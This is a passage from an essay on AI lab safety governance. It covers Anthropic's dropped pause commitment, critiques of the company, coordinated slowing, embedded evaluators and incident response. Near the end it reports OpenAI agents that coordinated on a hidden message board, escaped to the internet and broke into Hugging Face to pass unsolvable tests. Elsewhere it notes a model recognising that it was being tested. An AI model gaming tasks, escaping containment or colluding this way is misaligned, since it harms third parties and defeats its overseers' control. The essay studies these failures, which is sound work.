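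People who act on this argument also tend to create the competition they fear. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and founded Anthropic. Each company could sincerely believe it was the careful one, and there are now more companies in the race.

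Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. Since powerful AI may arrive regardless, the company thinks it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others. The bet also depends on timing, because a company could wait if the technology were a century away. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says very large effects may begin within a decade, but acknowledges that almost everyone who has made such claims about their own work has been wrong.

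Invented numbers can illustrate what the bet depends on. Suppose that without Anthropic, whichever company came first would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of coming first and would halve the risk if it did. The overall risk is then (1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 20%), or about 16.7%, so joining the race lowers the risk from 20%.

| Effect of joining on the race | Risk if Anthropic leads | Risk if a rival leads | Overall risk |
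|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Everyone hurries, and all risks rise by a quarter | 12.5% | 25% | 20.8% |
| Rivals copy its safeguards | 10% | 16% | 14% |

In the second case the world would be safer if the careful company stayed out, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals. Under these assumptions, the benefit disappears once competition raises everyone's risk by a fifth. Anthropic therefore has to show both that it is more careful than OpenAI and that its presence does not speed up the race too much.

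Anthropic's influence on its rivals counts in its favour. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023, and that eleven others have followed. Such frameworks then became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A small research institute probably could not have achieved this by writing papers.

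#### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the company's main assurance that it would stay careful. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety measures. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

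Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry. In return, Anthropic promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of non-binding safety goals. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though every company has that freedom.

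The company gave two main reasons. The first was that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to notice danger, since announcing that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives further reasons of his own in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed thieves within about two years unless it stopped development, perhaps for years, or did something nearly as drastic. He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high, so a pause would look like a false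 alarm. For example, Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make such weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Much of the anger concerned whether Anthropic had broken a promise. The old policy had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. The second version, in October 2024, broadened it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Few people seem to have noticed this. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person writes that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another says that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression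 that the policy was binding, though he told the commenters that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what. Another commenter complained that almost nobody had mentioned that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to gain enormously when the company sold shares.

Critics outside that forum were just as harsh. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks the company has basically given up on firm barriers to releasing a model and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf says the company had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on present harms, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Williams and Freund were fairly negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought an actual pause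 was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep.

They are right about honesty, but the change also damages the founding argument. A careful company at the frontier is worth having because it will act differently from its rivals when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A company that won't stop unless its rivals do can be only somewhat more careful than they are, and only while the disadvantage is small. Anthropic also overstates the point about perverse incentives. A company tempted to misjudge its own thresholds could let someone else judge them instead of removing the penalty. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee its public mission, has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports. Before that change, Williams and Freund had objected that the company would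 largely be evaluating itself.

They also argue that if Anthropic is right that no company can safely stop alone, it should campaign hard for rules that stop everyone. In March 2026, they thought Anthropic was doing less than its reasoning required. Amodei called for a slower pace six months later.

#### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, published an attack on Anthropic on 18 November 2026, just before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first" and uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It also says that the company has quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and asks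 people to reject the company's attempt to amass power.

At least 80 prominent people signed the statement, though they agree on little else. They range from Nate Soares, who opposes building superhuman AI with present methods, to Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Christopher Kutz also signed, as did Steven Pinker, who had trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with AI. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that all of them see the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

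This range of signatories makes the statement harder to dismiss as the work of one faction. But an Anthropic researcher can't use it to decide what to do, because the signatories want different things. Soares would want her and her competitors to stop, while Verdon presumably wants somebody to carry on quickly. A few signatories also have commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded the rival developer xAI and now runs another AI company.

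The charges differ in quality, and the charge of racing has good support. According to Mint, Anthropic's filing for its share offering described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. The offering raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Max Tegmark, another signatory, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public while boasting to investors about the same technology. Both statements can be honest, since a company has to tell investors about its risks and its advantages, but together they show that Anthropic expects to profit from the process it fears.

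"Weakened" is a fair description, but "quietly" is not, at least for the February change, since Anthropic announced it and Karnofsky defended it at length. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while supporting regulation in public. Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked this autumn, and in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objects that it would have overridden state laws without putting a strong enough federal standard in their place. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that any such override should be narrow and promised to revise the wording. He also said that the bill aimed to let the government ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. A company writing rules purely for its own benefit would be unlikely to include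 that power, though Anthropic might still gain from the override.

The conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic can't show its future systems will be safe, which is true of every frontier developer. It could also mean that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, but the statement offers no evidence for that, and SaferAI ranked Anthropic first, though with a low score, when it graded companies' written frameworks. The statement's introduction says that the rivals are racing too and singles Anthropic out for how it presents itself, so the case against Anthropic is mostly about honesty.

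Anthropic appears to have made no detailed public reply to the statement, and did not immediately answer The National's request for comment. Its closest answer came in September, after one of its researchers resigned with a similar accusation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company said it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. The first claim compares Anthropic with other companies, so it could be true even if all of them are unsafe.

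#### Facts that would decide the matter

The dispute over whether careful people should build first is partly about facts that people could find out, such as how far behind the rivals are. If the nearest rival would reach the same capability three months after Anthropic, a lone pause by Anthropic delays that capability by three months at most, and Karnofsky's case against pausing is strong. But if other companies are trying to catch up with Anthropic, its stopping might slow all of them.

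Another question is whether Anthropic behaves differently from its rivals when caution costs it money. The launches it has delayed, the share of its computing power that goes to safety work, and the number of serious incidents per model would be better evidence than its policies. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations during tests, which is evidence against a large difference between the companies.

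Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe a world without the company. Internal documents from Anthropic and its competitors would help. If rivals brought their launches forward in response to Claude, the second row of the table is more accurate than the first.

Employees can ask the company's leaders what would convince them that the bet had failed. The physicists at Los Alamos had not agreed on an answer, and most kept working after the German threat had gone. Anthropic has at least committed itself to a reason that others can test. It says it can't stop alone because competitors would overtake it, so it would have no reason left to continue if those competitors agreed to stop and inspectors could check that they had.

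## What the research community can do together

Researchers can start by sharing work on safety, keeping dangerous results out of print, or putting off one kind of experiment until they understand it better. These steps require less trust than an agreement to stop development with inspectors to check it, which would take more than AI companies have ever shown one another. Physicists once withheld papers and biologists once suspended experiments, and their experience is a useful guide to what might work for AI.

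### Safety research

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that instead of pursuing a fixed objective, a machine should be unsure what people want and learn their preferences from what they do. The off-switch game shows why such a machine would accept correction, but not how it could learn enough to be useful.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues took up that question in a 2016 paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, a person and a machine play a game in which both get the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine has to work this out from the person's choices, so the person has a reason to make choices that are easy to interpret.

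In an example from Russell's book, Harriet values a paper clip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents. Her robot, Robbie, knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. Harriet moves first and can make two paper clips, two staples or one of each. Robbie can then make 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Harriet considered only her own move, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. Robbie would conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $49.50, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, worth $1.00, Robbie concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth $50, for a total of $51.00. Harriet gives up ten cents on her own move to signal her preferences to Robbie, without the two having agreed on a code.

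The example works because Harriet calculates perfectly and Robbie is built to assume she does. Real people act on impulse and change their minds, so a machine that treats every choice as a deliberate signal will learn the wrong things about them. People also want incompatible things, and somebody has to decide how a machine should weigh one person's preferences against another's. Russell discusses both problems at length but doesn't claim to have solved them. Frontier developers do train models on human judgements of which answer is better, which is one way of learning from people's preferences. But they usually turn those judgements into a fixed score and train the model to maximise it, which brings back the fixed objective Russell objects to.

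#### The Singapore Consensus

Russell also sits on the steering committee of a much broader research programme, the Singapore Consensus. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in July, after a May meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. The second edition divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures. The last became a separate area this year because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

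One proposed priority is safety for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. By one estimate, these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep a dangerous ability from criminals for about a year at most. Research on vaccines, software repairs and screening orders for synthetic DNA would still help after that.

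They also want tests that work when a model can tell it is being tested. This is already a practical problem. Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, examined Claude 4.6, and the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Because these remarks were so frequent, Apollo concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of alignment.

Bengio and colleagues think rivals can share much of this work because it gives nobody a competitive edge, just as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Their argument is convincing for incident reports and test methods, but less so for alignment itself, because a model that does what its user intends is also a better product. Learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

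Bengio and colleagues' most uncomfortable remark is that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. These methods are prompting, further training, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. In the main text they write more cautiously that "some" incidents were "likely" preventable. The meeting took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its participants had earlier incidents in mind. Even the weaker claim implies that more research would not have stopped those incidents, because the companies weren't using what researchers already knew. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods.

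#### Its size and quality

Nobody has a good figure for safety's share of AI research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people are working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on safety. That share, under 1%, looks too low on any broad definition of safety work, given how many people contributed to the Singapore Consensus. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted papers instead and put safety at about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022. That count is old and excludes unpublished company research.

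AI systems may soon do much of this research. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. Such systems could expand the research effort faster than universities can train people, but somebody still has to check that a failure is gone rather than harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers already use AI to oversee AI, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify this oversight.

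Human researchers' work also gets too little checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine seriously discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie judged every paper himself while proposing a code of conduct to fix the problem. If a quarter of alignment papers had such a check, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in 18. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most alignment papers have one, and research without such checks is a poor basis for a safety case.

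### Publication and review

Other people can check a result only if they can see it, but some results would help people do harm. Nuclear physicists had to improvise when they faced this conflict, and Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure to deal with it.

In early 1939, Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he asked colleagues not to publish on whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits. A chain reaction would depend on those neutrons. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to wait, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris went ahead and reported in *Nature* in March that uranium does release them. The researchers in America then published their own results. The attempt at secrecy had failed by April, when the French estimated that each fission released more than three neutrons.

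The second attempt, in 1940, went better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee under the National Research Council, and journal editors agreed to send it papers on fission. Scientists whose papers the committee held back could still share them with approved colleagues and kept their claim to priority. Louis Turner's paper on how uranium-238 could yield atomic energy reached the *Physical Review* in May 1940 and came out in 1946. By the summer of 1940, the war had made the danger obvious, and Paris was under German occupation.

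Secrecy may have slowed the Germans down. Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs. German physicists measured impure graphite, got too high a figure for absorption, and chose heavy water, which was scarce, for their reactor. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. Secrecy also drew attention to the American work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

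#### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version in February 2019, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Outside partners studied the risks in the meantime. In August, two graduate students from Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. OpenAI released its own full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

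The delay gave OpenAI time to build a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. Nobody knows what people would have done with the model in February, so it's impossible to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. The episode does show that one company's secrecy can be short-lived when its model is cheap to copy. Frontier models now cost far more to train, so students can't copy them, but by the Singapore estimate other companies still release comparable models for free within about a year.

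#### Impact statements

Conferences have tried to make authors think about harm before they publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors who saw no consequences to discuss could write that the section did not apply.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements for a 2021 study. Authors wrote about privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were and how sure they were that these effects would happen. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded in 2022 that the conference had needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. A vague paragraph was enough to meet the requirement, and authors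 had little to gain from describing a serious danger in their own work.

NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist in 2021. Its 2025 rules require authors to state whether they discuss possible negative effects and whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The conference rejects papers that lack the checklist, but answering "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. ICML, another leading conference, asked for an impact statement in 2025 and supplied a ready-made sentence for authors who saw nothing that "must be specifically highlighted here". A quick form will not stop a dangerous paper, but it may prompt a student to ask a question that nobody in the research group has asked.

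Conference rules apply only to submitted papers, so they also miss the people who matter most here. A frontier developer can train the most capable model in the world without filling in the checklist that a university researcher has to complete for a small experiment.

### A voluntary moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other scientists had found an easy way to join DNA from different species, and many laboratories wanted to use it.

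Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also called for an international meeting to decide how to proceed, and about 150 people attended it at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

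They replaced the pause with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and participants agreed that a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders in 1976. It later relaxed them as experience suggested most of the experiments were safer than feared.

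As far as anyone knows, every laboratory respected the pause, and there were good reasons why it held:

- It covered two kinds of experiment, and biologists could carry on with nearly everything else.
- Few laboratories had the skills, and most of the scientists knew one another.
- The people asking for the pause were leaders in the field and were giving up experiments of their own.
- Everyone knew roughly when it would end, because the letter promised a meeting.
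- Hardly anyone yet had money at stake. Genentech, the first company to build its business on the method, began in 1976.
- Governments and funding bodies could have punished a laboratory that ignored it.

Critics called Asilomar narrow because the organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Participants discussed whether a bacterium might escape much more than whether people wanted the technology or who should control it. Senator Edward Kennedy thought the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Critics also thought the effort self-serving, because a field that writes its own rules may avoid stricter ones from outside. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months while a panel of ordinary citizens reviewed them.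 The panel let the work go ahead with some extra precautions.

Kennedy was right about who made the decision, but keeping the question narrow was also one of the reasons the pause worked. If Berg had asked biologists to settle the ethics of altering human genes first, the pause would probably have collapsed or never begun. The danger turned out to be smaller than people feared, and scientists gave up little by pausing, so the episode doesn't show that they would keep to a pause that cost them billions of dollars.

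In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell and Bengio signed it, but none of the leading laboratories paused. The letter asked companies to stop their main business, and the request did not come from the heads of those companies. A closer equivalent of Berg's letter would come from the leading laboratories and call for a pause on one or two kinds of experiment, such as training hacking agents on machines with a live internet connection. It would also set a date for a meeting to decide what should replace the pause.

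### Coordinated slowing

AI company staff came closer to this in the summer of 2026, though they asked for much less. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei and two other founders of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

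The open letter from frontier lab employees is a request to prepare for slowing down, not to slow down now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. That probably helped it attract signatures, which soon passed 1,200. It also means that a company head could sign the letter and start a larger training run the next day without contradicting it.

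#### The dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that development may need to slow but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The table uses invented scores to illustrate this for two AI companies, and each score is that of the company making the choice.

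| Its choice | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, when they could each have had 3 if neither raced. Promising not to race doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise. Only an outside penalty would change the result.

But the score of 4 is right only if a company enjoys winning the race. If its leaders believe that even a lone racer might lose control of its system, they should score that outcome lower, say at 2. Slowing down is then better when the rival slows (3 against 2), though racing is still better when the rival races (1 against 0). If the chance that the rival will slow is *p*, slowing down scores 3*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is better once *p* is above one half,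 so each company needs only to believe that the other is more likely than not to slow.

In this second situation, inspectors who can confirm that the rival has slowed may be enough to make an agreement hold, whereas in the first only a government could enforce one. Amodei and Altman talk as if they were in the second. But their investors may value the outcomes differently, and the original table would still apply to a third company that doesn't fear losing control.

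American competition law may be another obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several things laboratories could do together, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried joint testing. An agreed pause is harder to defend because competition law is partly meant to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies even if they would win, and suggests new laws or official guidance to protect genuine safety work. Anthropic asked regulators for such guidance in 2024. A company that cites competition law as its reason for not slowing down should be able to show that it has asked for permission.

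#### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI joined OpenAI in supporting his call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Huang and Trump rejected it. Supporting the call required little at that stage. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

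By early December the industry had not announced a joint slowdown, although single companies had paused some of their own work. OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds on 30 November, but nothing enforces them yet. In the only detailed outside measurement of a company's speed, METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research and found no major bottleneck ahead. Nearly all of the year it measured came before the essay in which Anthropic's head asked everyone to slow down, so the result shows how fast the company was moving at the time of that request, but not that it ignored its own advice.

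The companies' next joint promise was the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, so Huang could sign it without changing his mind about Amodei's essay. The accord covers part of Amodei's first step and leaves out the other two.

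#### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, too late to catch a failure like the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. Testers can't learn about such procedures by questioning the model.

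Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

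Other evaluators at Anthropic have much less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the company's risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. The two companies already run a joint business group, and some evaluators have published an open letter against such arrangements, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic itself says that evaluators need financial independence. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its staff still have a commercial reason to keep the client happy.

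OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as pilots.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice (six people, four months) |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and how well its monitors work |
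| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks) |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The teams' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four teams seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask for more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

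The rules on interviews matter because staff know where the problems are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as explaining that it can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. This lets Apollo remain honest, but an engineer still has to go through her employer to describe a fault. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, and thinks it may well satisfy the White House accord. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but left out Altman's stronger promise.

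Neither company's embedded team seems to have published a report by early December. METR published three reports on Anthropic in the autumn under earlier arrangements, and they show what the new terms need to fix. The October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from the report.

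In November METR had much better access and reached a less reassuring conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company has good reason to interpret its own threshold generously, and outside evaluators are there to find disagreements like this one.

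According to METR's November study of Anthropic's speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. This is a good reason, and Szilard had the same one for keeping neutron measurements out of print, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead.

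Breit's committee let physicists it trusted read the papers it held back, which suggests a way around this. AI companies could let a second group of evaluators, with no ties to METR or Anthropic, see the redacted evidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. An agreement to slow down would need something similar at every company that joined, since each would want proof of its rivals' speed without having to show them how it trains its models.

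## Responding to failures, and dissenting inside a laboratory

Even good outside evaluators will miss some failures, so a laboratory needs to decide in advance what it will do when an agent escapes. OpenAI had to work out part of its response in July 2026 while its agents were still active. It later published an unusually detailed account, so outsiders can check how well it responded.

### What to do after a failure

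When a laboratory learns that one of its systems has harmed somebody, it should take these steps:

1. Contain the system. Stop the runs involved, cut their network access and lock up every copy of the model. If nobody knows which run is to blame, stop every run that might be.
2. Notify the people harmed. They have passwords to change and damage to look for, so they need to hear before the investigation is over.
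3. Preserve the records. Wiping a compromised server destroys evidence, so staff should copy it first.
4. Admit outside investigators, who may ask for records that the company did not think to offer.
5. Publish what happened, including mistakes in the company's own response, so that other laboratories can look for the same faults.
6. Correct the causes. These usually include a missed warning or unclear authority as well as a flaw in the software.
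7. Set conditions for restarting, and do it before the pressure to restart builds up.

An early notice will contain mistakes, but a company should still send it, call it preliminary and correct it later. A very detailed report could teach criminals how to repeat the attack, so the company can leave the technical method out of the public version while still disclosing who ignored which alert.

### The breach of Hugging Face

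Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with several safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Without being told to, agents stuck on such tasks found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for a way to pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

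| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert points to the hacking test, and OpenAI's on-call staff let it continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers its own role and tells Hugging Face |
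| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest run |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |

#### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know how significant this was. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the company's findings as showing a failure to notice and act on several signs.

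The restart on 7 July was the worst mistake. Two days earlier, responders had found that agents had administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' passwords, according to OpenAI's technical report. These steps were good, but they dealt only with the route the agents had already used. The responders had not asked why the agents kept trying to get out, and the test still contained tasks that nobody could solve. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

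Warning signs are clearer in hindsight, and a single odd alert among thousands might have meant nothing. But by 5 July, OpenAI knew that software under test had taken control of part of the company's network. Two days was too little time to understand how that had happened. The company now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

#### Containment and notice

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it closed the flaws, replaced stolen passwords, hired outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff did not find Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved until after another internal alert on 19 July. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that two of them were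 passwords it had already replaced.

OpenAI did well to notify Hugging Face the same day it learned that its models were behind the breach, and to go public a day later. By then, five days had passed since Hugging Face's own disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. During those five days, Hugging Face was investigating an attacker it could not identify.

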